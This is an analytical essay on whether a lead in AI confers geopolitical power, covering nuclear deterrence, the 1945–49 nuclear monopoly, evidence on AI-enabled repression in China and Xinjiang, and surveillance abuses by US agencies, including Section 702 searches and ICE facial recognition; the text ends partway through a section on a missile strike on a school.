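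China's industrial capacity gives it another way to catch up. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. It doubts that denying China chips can offset this and China's lead in new electricity capacity. These advantages would matter most if software became easy to copy while robots and power stations remained slow to build, and less if AI could quickly design and build the factories that the country leading in AI lacked.

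Adoption may also take longer than people at the frontier expect. A separate RAND paper on productivity suggests that AI may resemble earlier transformational technologies, whose economic effects took time to appear. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that spreads a new technology through its whole economy gains more power than the country that first invents it. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which the Elliott School summarises, supports this theory with studies of past industrial revolutions and statistical evidence.

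Ding's argument applies to general-purpose technologies, which have uses in nearly every sector. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he gives electricity as an example. Such a technology can raise productivity on farms and in factories and offices, but only after many people learn how to use it. A country therefore needs what Ding calls skill infrastructure, such as schools and universities that train large numbers of ordinary engineers, and cannot rely on a few brilliant laboratories instead.

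One of his cases is Japan in the 1980s. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of the book, recounts that Japan excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and that many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American employers used computers in more of the economy, helped by a broad supply of software engineers and computer scientists, and the United States stayed ahead.

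Japan's case is good evidence that leading a few prominent industries isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that adoption decided the outcome, because Japan also suffered a financial crash and a long slump in the 1990s.

The theory does not clearly favour either side in today's rivalry. Ding judged in 2024 that the United States was better placed to spread AI through its economy. An earlier essay in China Leadership Monitor likewise described a Chinese "AI implementation gap", citing the country's limited adoption of other information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled practitioners. The Cipher Brief piece argues that China is probably spreading AI faster, and points to cheap open-weight models and more than 100 million daily users of ByteDance's chatbot. Chatbot use is weak evidence of productivity in factories and offices, so neither view has decisive support yet.

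The larger doubt about applying Ding's theory to AGI is that AGI might do the skilled workers' jobs itself. Computers spread slowly partly because people had to learn to program them and reorganise their work around them. A system that could do the programming and plan the reorganisation would remove much of that delay, though laws, customers and physical equipment would still slow adoption. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that labour markets, public finances and consumer demand could also let other countries gain more than the two leaders in frontier models.

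### Nuclear deterrence

Even if a lead survives copying and slow adoption, nuclear weapons limit what a country can do with it. A nuclear power deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker. To dominate such a state militarily, a country therefore needs a way to stop it from retaliating.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that AGI would easily let a country overcome nuclear deterrence. The United States divides its nuclear weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. The weapons are simple by modern standards and are not networked, which makes them hard to hack, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be more vulnerable. Churning seawater limits how far the sound of a submarine's engine carries, which would constrain even a more intelligent sensor.

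A disarming strike would also have to be almost perfect. Against an arsenal of 600 warheads, a strike that destroyed 95% would leave 30, enough to destroy many cities. In Luisa Rodriguez's interview with the analyst Sam Winter-Levy and a colleague, an attempt at dominance is described as a massive gamble even at that level of success.

A government that feared a disarming strike could also make its weapons harder to neutralise. It might let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. Goldstein and Salib consider these measures extremely dangerous because they would make accidental nuclear war more likely. A lead in AI could therefore make the world more dangerous without giving the leader power over other countries.

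The faster AI progresses, the less time rivals would have to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had acquired working intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been tempted to strike before Moscow could diversify its forces, and Moscow to strike first. In reality, both sides had time to protect their weapons. An intelligence explosion could remove that time, so it is the most serious reason to doubt that deterrence would hold.

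Even if deterrence held, the leader could gain a good deal. Nuclear threats are credible only when a country's vital interests are at stake, and American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to win proxy wars more easily and to start more of them. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would be much worse off, and a rival's lead in AI could mean lasting subordination for them even if no great power could conquer another.

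### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States is one clear historical case of a country that alone had a revolutionary weapon. It used two atomic bombs against Japan in August 1945 and had no nuclear rival until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The monopoly benefited the United States. It probably hastened Japan's surrender, though historians dispute how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. It also helped the United States reassure Western Europe when the Soviet Union had far more troops on the continent. In April 1949, North American and European countries formed NATO.

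But the United States could not use its nuclear monopoly to control its main rival. The Soviet Union imposed communist governments on much of Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States sent bombers to Britain during the blockade but relied on an airlift to supply the city. Communist forces were also winning the civil war in China.

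Several things limited how much power the United States gained from its early lead in nuclear weapons. It had only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union before the Soviet army overran Western Europe. Using them in a dispute over Berlin or Prague would have been disproportionate, so Soviet leaders could doubt that the United States would do it. American leaders were also unwilling to start a preventive war. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. Much of the influence the United States did gain came from its economy, which paid for the reconstruction of Western Europe.

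This record is strong evidence against the idea that a technological monopoly automatically gives its owner control of other countries, but it is a less reliable guide to AI. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions how well the atomic age fits superintelligence. One difference is that the leader in AI might not know when its lead had ended. American aircraft found traces of the Soviet test within days, but Stokes considers AI harder to monitor than a nuclear programme in many respects, because most of its inputs also have civilian uses, according to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026).

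A lead in AI could also be easier to use than a lead in atomic weapons. A government can use AI to apply pressure in small steps, such as hacking a ministry or cutting off a company's access to models, whereas it could do little with an atomic bomb except threaten to use it or kill people on a massive scale. AI might also help the leading country build better AI and a larger economy, which atomic bombs did not do for the United States. If it did, four years could be long enough for the leader to pull far ahead, unless the follower could copy its AI as quickly as the Soviet Union copied the bomb.

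## Does AI make authoritarian governments stronger?

A dictator depends on police officers, informers, censors, judges, prison guards and soldiers to carry out repression, and any of them can do it badly or refuse. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and some 189,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. On 9 October that year around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed forces waiting in the city let them pass. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, lost his post nine days later.

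Relying on many people to enforce its rule limits an authoritarian government in two ways. It is expensive, so most governments can watch only a small part of the population closely. Enforcers can also refuse to act, so an order that enough of them find intolerable may never take effect. AI could weaken both limits, but probably not at the same speed. Repression involves watching people, judging which of them are dangerous and punishing them. Cameras and software already do much of the watching in China. Judging is harder to automate, and in 2026 people still do almost all the punishing.

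### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best measurements of whether AI helps a government suppress unrest concern facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They combined these with 28,023 contracts, found among almost three million government contracts, in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. To measure innovation, they used the official register in which Chinese firms have to list new software.

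Local police bought more AI after unrest in their prefecture, the level of government below a province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

It is harder to show that the purchases worked. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protests. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which no police chief can choose. An algorithm selected the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The economists then asked whether protest-friendly weather produced less unrest where the police already had more AI.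 In simplified form, they estimated:

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather) + other factors

"AI" is the stock of AI from past police purchases, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. If AI helps the police suppress unrest, *c* should be negative. The estimates were 0.92 for *b* and −0.23 for *c*. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in protest-friendly weather increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the same rise increased unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less.

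Police who had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced the effect of the weather by at least half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals, banks and schools. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects better-run local governments, which might buy more technology and have fewer protests.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. The main estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, although two of the four versions pass it. The weather is close to random, but AI purchases are not, so prefectures that bought more may also have tightened control in other ways. The economists checked police hiring and the career incentives of local leaders, and neither explained the result, but there may be other differences that the data don't capture. The estimate also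 covers only the part of unrest that varies with the weather, so it doesn't show that AI prevents a quarter of all Chinese protests. Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

The same study has some of the most direct evidence on human enforcers. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The departments still needed people to act on what the software found, but they apparently needed fewer.

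Police contracts also helped the companies that won them. The economists call a contract politically motivated if a security agency signed it just after a quarter of above-median unrest. Two years after its first such contract, a firm had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, perhaps because firms could reuse what they had learned from government data. The contracts also tripled a firm's likelihood of starting to export, but only about 1% of the firms with such contracts exported at all.

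Together, these results describe a cycle in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, and police money and data help firms build better AI for the police to buy. That contradicts the common expectation that autocracies will fall behind because they stifle innovation. However, the study covers only facial recognition and cannot show whether that technology drew engineers and investment away from other kinds of AI.

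### Sales to other governments

Chinese surveillance technology would matter more to the rest of the world if it strengthened autocrats elsewhere. Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected deals from company announcements and news reports. The 2025 version of the study covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, and the United States was second, with 215. The two countries had different customers:

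| Importing countries (100 largest economies) | Average deals with all exporters | With China | With the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, but they are also richer and buy more of most things. The economists allowed for this by comparing surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment. China's exports of those other products were split about equally between mature democracies and the group of autocracies and weak democracies. Compared with those exports, its surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to an autocracy or weak democracy. For American exports, the estimated difference was close to zero. American firms may be less willing to publicise sales to dictators, which would make that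 estimate too low, although some do announce such deals.

Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Their purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but purchases of other advanced technology did not. In years of unrest, mature democracies didn't buy more surveillance AI from China, and autocracies didn't buy more from the United States.

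Election quality declined between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese AI during periods of high unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the AI caused the decline. A government that wants more control may buy cameras, import weapons and harass the opposition as part of the same effort. To isolate the AI's effect, researchers would need a case where chance gave the AI to one government but not to a similar one, much as weather caused more unrest in some Chinese prefectures than in others.

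Two comparisons suggest that the buyer's political system matters more than the seller's. Elections did not deteriorate in mature democracies that bought Chinese AI. Elections deteriorated about as much in autocracies and weak democracies that bought American AI during unrest as in those that bought Chinese AI, although that estimate is less certain. China sells to such governments more often than the United States does, but the study cannot show whether they would have found another supplier if China had refused.

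The economists also found that among these countries, only 1 of the 21 that imported a lot of Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported little. This is weak evidence because the numbers are small. If imports made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still arise by chance about 11% of the time.

### False alarms and missed threats

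Recognising a known face is much easier than predicting who will cause trouble next month. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI will keep failing at such prediction on the scale of a whole population. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police investigate, and choosing it creates what the paper calls the autocrat's calibration dilemma. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who may turn against the government, but if it is high, they miss real opponents.

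An example with invented numbers shows why the problem is so severe. Suppose that a city has 10 million adults and that 1,000 of them are secretly organising against the government. The police can choose between three thresholds:

| Threshold (invented figures) | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged | Organisers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: flags 99% of organisers and 5% of everyone else | 990 | 10 | 499,950 | 0.2% |
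| Middle: flags 90% and 1% | 900 | 100 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| High: flags 50% and 0.01% | 500 | 500 | about 1,000 | 33% |

Organisers are so rare that more than 99 of every 100 people the middle setting flags are innocent, even though that setting sounds accurate. If an officer needs a working day to check each person, the checks will occupy about 400 officers for a year, using up much of the labour the government saved on watching people.

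The police can change this arithmetic by testing people twice, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in thinking that no amount of computing power can change it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a language model reads the messages of everyone the middle setting flags, keeps 90% of the organisers and clears 99% of the innocent. That leaves 810 organisers and about 1,000 innocent people, so almost half of those still flagged are organisers. The gain would be smaller if both tests made the same mistakes, for instance by misreading the same slang. But cheap automated checking could make the dilemma much less severe.

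Better software would help less with the other problems described in this research. People adapt to surveillance by wearing masks, inventing code words and leaving their phones at home, so a system trained on last year's behaviour looks for the wrong signs. Officials also have reasons to corrupt the data. Local officials may conceal unrest if their superiors want calm, or exaggerate threats if they want vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems may overstate how well their products work. The leadership could end up with precise-looking figures that are a poor guide to what people think.

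During the covid pandemic, China introduced an app that gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine them to their home. In 2022, during a crisis at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That may have helped the officials for a few days, but it showed the public that a supposedly medical system could be used for political purposes.

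In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against the covid lockdowns, many of them holding blank sheets of paper. The government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, but it did help the police find people afterwards. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports that officers came to the homes of protesters who had covered their faces and had never spoken to the police, and warned them not to protest again.

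Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen a ruler by identifying people already on file, removing predictable content and sorting leads for officers to follow. Their argument is therefore compatible with the Chinese evidence on facial recognition, which the police can use against people who have already joined a protest. The two differ mainly in emphasis, and a government that can reliably find protesters afterwards may not need to predict who they will be.

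### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

The Chinese government has tried predictive policing on a whole population in Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. For its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that connects officials to the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it.

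Officials enter personal details into the platform, including people's height, blood type, religious practice and car colour. They collect these during home visits, at street checks and in the "political education" camps where the government has detained Muslims. Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones add information about where people go. The platform flags anything it treats as abnormal and sends an officer an "investigative mission". The officer questions the person or their relatives, may search their phone, and records in the platform whether they seem suspicious. The platform also generates lists of people for officials to consider for detention.

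The app flags many ordinary things, such as using more electricity than normal, using a phone registered to someone else, staying abroad "too long" and being related to someone with a new phone number. It also treats avoiding the neighbours or the front door as suspicious, and it lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp.

Much of this requires no advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that many of the rules were simple conditions, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to another person. The investigators examined only a November 2017 version of the app. They could not log in or see the central system, which may have done more sophisticated analysis. They also could not tell how many detentions the platform caused.

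The Chinese government dealt with the calibration dilemma in Xinjiang largely by tolerating false alarms. The authorities had written orders to detain everyone who "ought to be taken", and by credible estimates the camps held up to one million people. Early versions of the platform misidentified some people and wrongly classed others as high-risk, but according to Ryan and colleagues the police were under orders to follow it without question. False alarms restrain a government only if it cares about the people it wrongly accuses or fears their anger. Chinese leaders had less to fear from a heavily guarded minority than from the crowds who protested in several cities in 2022. The dilemma may therefore give the majority some protection but a persecuted minority very little.

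Even with the platform, the government still needed enforcers, at least at first. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor families, and later required some of these officials to stay in Muslim homes. One official described colleagues working until their eyes were red to keep up with the work the platform created.

But the app also monitored the enforcers, recording an officer's location with each entry and scoring officials on how well they completed their tasks. The government was detaining officials it considered disloyal, and those from ethnic minorities were in particular danger, so an officer who wanted to spare a neighbour had good reason to fear leaving a gap in the record. A ruler can thus use software to weaken the enforcers' veto without dismissing any of them.

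### Language models in censorship and policing

Facial recognition can identify a person in a crowd but does not reveal what that person thinks. Language models can read messages, summarise files and draft reports, work that used to require many literate and reasonably loyal staff. Chinese agencies began adopting these models quickly in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open-weight model.

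Ryan and colleagues found examples at each stage of criminal justice:

- The city of Hangzhou added DeepSeek's model to its "City Brain", a platform that combines data from across the city and that the police also use. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said that their DeepSeek-based platform could analyse the movements of suspects and vehicles.
- Prosecutors in Shanghai began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023. Their system reviews evidence and recommends sentences.
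- The prison administration in Fujian province said that it was using DeepSeek to build profiles of prisoners from their communications, family background and risk assessments.

The Shanghai system also limits human discretion. When it recommends prosecution or prison, prosecutors can still choose something more lenient, but they have to explain why and complete an approval form, which leaves a record. Shanghai prosecutors use an older system to help decide whom to arrest and whom to release, and defence lawyers cannot examine it.

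AI censorship is more advanced. Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, which has created a market for cheap and reliable censorship. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance built systems for their own platforms, and big technology companies now sell censorship tools to smaller firms. The software checks text, images, audio and video, deletes obvious violations within seconds and passes doubtful cases to human reviewers.

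Chinese companies still need human content reviewers, who handle satire, coded language and sudden changes in the party line. ASPI reviewed about 100 Chinese advertisements for these jobs from 2025 and found that employers wanted political judgement and a sense of which news might become sensitive. The most common pay was only 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. Many of the jobs also involved reporting the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it. The reviewers are thus helping to automate their own jobs, and ASPI expects demand for them to shrink. Chinese models have improved a good deal since the advertisements appeared, so demand may already have fallen.

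The Chinese state is also trying to close a gap in minority languages. Commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because few customers would pay for better ones. A state-funded laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is therefore developing models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. One of its aims is to monitor public opinion in those languages, including in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The government is paying for a capability that the market would not have produced, which is some evidence that political aims can shape AI independently of commercial ones.

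Nathan Attrill, who co-wrote the ASPI study, said that AI lets the party watch more people with less effort, according to KION, a Californian broadcaster. That is plausible, but the study shows what agencies have bought and announced, not what effect it has had. Nobody has yet measured the effect of language models as the weather study did for facial recognition. Police departments and their suppliers also like to look advanced, and ASPI warns that some of the capabilities they describe may be marketing or propaganda. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the study, and ASPI receives part of its funding from the Australian and other governments. However, much of the evidence comes from the documents of Chinese officials, who had no reason to make their agencies look repressive to foreign readers.

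### Who carries out the orders?

AI has changed punishment less than any other part of repression. After the 2022 protests, the Iranian government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the cameras failed to make women comply, and in January 2026 millions of people joined the country's largest protests since 1979. The government survived by having armed men fire on the crowds, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. It also used foreign militias, a long-used way around the enforcers' veto, because foreigners are less likely to have friends or relatives in the crowd.

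Iran's rulers still needed thousands of people willing to kill. The obedient robot soldiers that Aschenbrenner expects would take away human soldiers' power to stop a crackdown by refusing orders, but no government has anywhere near enough such robots yet. Until one does, AI probably strengthens an authoritarian government most against scattered opponents, whom it can find and intimidate one at a time. It helps much less once so many people are in the streets that the outcome depends on whether soldiers obey.

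Few of the tools that governments already use for repression depend on frontier models. Facial recognition was in wide commercial use by the early 2020s, and many of the rules in Xinjiang's app could have run on a computer from the 1990s. A longer American lead in AI would therefore mainly delay the automation of work that still needs people, such as interpreting ambiguous speech or using force. It would do so only if that work requires better AI than China can build or buy.

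## Do democracies misuse surveillance and military AI?

People who argue for a democratic lead in AI assume that elections, courts and a free press would restrain an elected government that had very powerful AI. Democracies have used surveillance technology for decades and AI for several years, so their record is a partial test of that assumption. The relevant questions in each case are what the government did, how many people were affected, whether its actions were lawful, how the public found out and whether anyone put things right.

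Legality alone is too weak a standard for judging misuse, because courts and legislatures approved some of the worst abuses. The record is also skewed, since secret abuses can't be counted and a country with a free press will uncover more of its own than a country without one. A long list of known American abuses is therefore partly evidence that abuses in the United States get exposed.

### Three cases from American history

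After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans by neighbourhood, and in some cities by block. The army used them to plan the forced removal of about 120,000 people from the West Coast, roughly two thirds of them American citizens. Congress suspended the confidentiality of census answers in 1942, and the Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944. In 1988, 46 years after the removal began, Congress apologised to the survivors and paid each of them $20,000. The detentions were public knowledge, but the bureau's part in them took much longer to establish. Its director apologised in 2000, and in 2007 two researchers published documents showing that it had also handed over some individual names and addresses.

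From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme called COINTELPRO to disrupt groups it considered subversive, including the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, civil rights organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents forged letters, tried to get people fired and sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he read as a demand that he kill himself. Investigators later counted more than 2,000 approved operations, many of them illegal. The programme was exposed by burglars, not by Congress or the courts, after they broke into an FBI office in Pennsylvania in March 1971 and posted its files to newspapers. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. The reforms that followed included permanent intelligence committees in Congress and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which created a special court to approve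 national-security wiretaps.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of most Americans. The records covered numbers, times and durations, not what people said. A special court had secretly approved this collection since 2006. Three months before the leak, the Director of National Intelligence had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted the next month to end it. Snowden still faces espionage charges and lives in Russia.

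In both the FBI and NSA cases, courts and legislators acted only after someone broke the law to inform the public. Oversight that depends on people breaking the law is fragile, though the official checks did work once the public knew.

### Searching Americans' messages under Section 702

Snowden's leak also drew attention to Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008. It requires American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad whom intelligence agencies target. The court approves the general procedures once a year but not the individual targets. The collection includes messages from Americans who write to a target, and an FBI agent can later search it for an American's name without a warrant. The agent needs an intelligence purpose, specific facts suggesting that the search will find something relevant, and reasonably narrow search terms.

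The government credits the programme with contributing to most of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026). The dispute is mainly about searches for information about Americans. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that improper searches began to rise in about 2016. This was partly because FBI systems included the Section 702 data in every search unless an agent opted out, and let an agent run thousands of names at once under a single justification.

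In 2018 the FISA court found that the way the FBI conducted its searches violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, but the searches continued. In 2020 and 2021 Justice Department reviewers reported improper searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the US Capitol, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress. A court opinion released in May 2023 put the number of improper searches at over 278,000, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. That figure counts searches, not people, and not every search exposed someone's messages. Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) quotes the court as saying that one set of searches had not led agents to open any raw communications.

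The FBI then changed the default so that agents had to opt in, and required approval for sensitive searches. In April 2024 Congress required approval for every search about an American. The inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the widespread improper searching appeared to have stopped and that most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. The office declined to say that the problem was over because it had only a year of data since the new law.

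The FBI's own count of its searches about Americans also fell steeply, from up to 3.4 million in 2021 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. A new counting method explains part of the early fall. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for a warrant requirement, considers the 2024 and 2025 figures incomplete. In August 2024 officials learned that FBI agents were using a filter that listed everyone in contact with a foreign target and let the agents pick out one person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it did not count these uses and the Justice Department did not audit them. The filter remained available until early 2025. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has told Congress that more than 99% of its searches are compliant, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke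 on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, but that percentage can't include searches that nobody logged.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress could not agree on whether agents should need a warrant. Collection has continued because the law lets existing court approvals run until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026), which will happen on 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* cites November testimony by the Director of National Intelligence that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection. Legislators from both parties had refused the president's request for a simple renewal. That was a serious check on the executive, but five months after the lapse it had changed little in practice.

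### Face scanning and immigration enforcement

None of these abuses depended on AI, but democracies were also early users of AI surveillance. In a 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the political scientist Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, including 51% of liberal democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. In his 2022 update, he found it in 97 of 179 countries. The index records whether a country uses the technology at all, lawfully or not, so it measures adoption, which rises with wealth, and is a poor measure of misuse.

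In the United States, the most disputed recent use is in immigration enforcement. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 238 uses of AI in its January 2026 public inventory, almost 40% more than in July 2025, according to *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people, added 24 of them. Some entries are mundane, such as a tool that checks whether an identity photo is good enough for a work permit. Others predate the current administration, including a score that estimates how likely a migrant is to miss required check-ins.

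The best known of the systems is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have used since May 2025. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app looks for a match in government databases. Journalists at 404 Media revealed the app from leaked emails and put the number of photographs in its collection at about 200 million. Even American citizens have no right to refuse a scan, according to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian report that draws on the Guardian.

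Illinois and Chicago sued DHS over the app in January 2026. They say in their complaint that agents have used it in the field more than 100,000 times and that DHS keeps the data for up to 15 years, whatever the person's age or citizenship. Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* describes one of the encounters in the complaint. Agents stopped a 16-year-old on a bicycle who said he was a citizen but was carrying no identification, and one agent asked another, "Can you do facial?"

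Even a low error rate would affect many people at this scale. If 1% of scans returned the wrong person, 100,000 scans would produce about 1,000 false identifications. Hendrix cites a raid in which the app misidentified the same woman twice, although ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status.

ICE also uses ELITE, a tool made by the data-analysis company Palantir. It shows agents a map of possible deportation targets, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be right. DHS decided that ELITE was not "high-impact", a label that brings extra safeguards. DHS reasoned that the tool's output is not a principal basis for decisions, but sworn testimony in an Oregon case makes that hard to accept. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that ICE used the tool to find areas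 with many people who had an "immigration nexus", which could include naturalised citizens. Witnesses also said its leads were generally not accurate.

### The monitoring of protesters

In early 2026 DHS sent thousands of agents to Minnesota in an operation called Metro Surge. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, an opinion piece by Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), cites the city of Minneapolis's estimate that the operation led to 4,000 arrests and describes facial recognition as integral to it. Agents scanned protesters and observers as well as suspected migrants.

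Nicole Cleland, a 56-year-old volunteer who observes ICE operations, was driving behind an agent she had never met on 10 January when he stopped and addressed her by name. She says he told her he had facial recognition. Three days later, the government revoked her membership of two schemes that speed up airport checks, without giving a reason. According to local activists, agents have told at least seven citizens that they were being recorded with facial recognition. One agent told a protester that she was now in a "domestic terrorism" database. These accounts appear in Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations*, which also describes how the FBI used protest videos posted online to identify a suspect in a property damage case.

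According to a Wired report cited by The New Republic, more than 100 agents infiltrated or watched meetings, marches and strikes in Minnesota. Besides face scanning, the agency reportedly used drones, licence-plate readers, financial tracking and messages from Signal chats.

DHS rejects the charge of misuse. It says Mobile Fortify is lawful, violates neither privacy nor constitutional rights, uses a high threshold for a match and searches only limited immigration databases. Palantir says its work for ICE is meant to identify noncitizens. The defence would be stronger if the rules had come before the technology. The Week's *ICE's facial scanning is the tip of the surveillance iceberg* reports that CBP considered its monitoring of the app sufficient, while ICE said it was still developing its own.

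Courts have not settled whether the scanning is lawful. In the Oregon case, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction on 27 February 2026 after finding that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests without warrants, but the order covers the arrests, not the software that led agents to people. In September a judge dismissed a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota over force against protesters and observers (O'Neal, 2026, *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed*). Observers in Maine have also sued. Records in their case show how ICE's data on a person can reach the systems that border officers use to screen travellers, according to Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. This makes Cleland's suspicion that she lost her travel privileges for observing ICE more plausible,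 but does not prove it.

Congress has helped expand the surveillance. A law signed in July 2025 raised ICE's annual budget from about $8 billion to about $28 billion. In January 2026, House Democrats introduced a bill that would limit apps such as Mobile Fortify to official border crossings.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of the cause comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

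The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base, and by 2018 it had a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The database therefore still listed the site as military.

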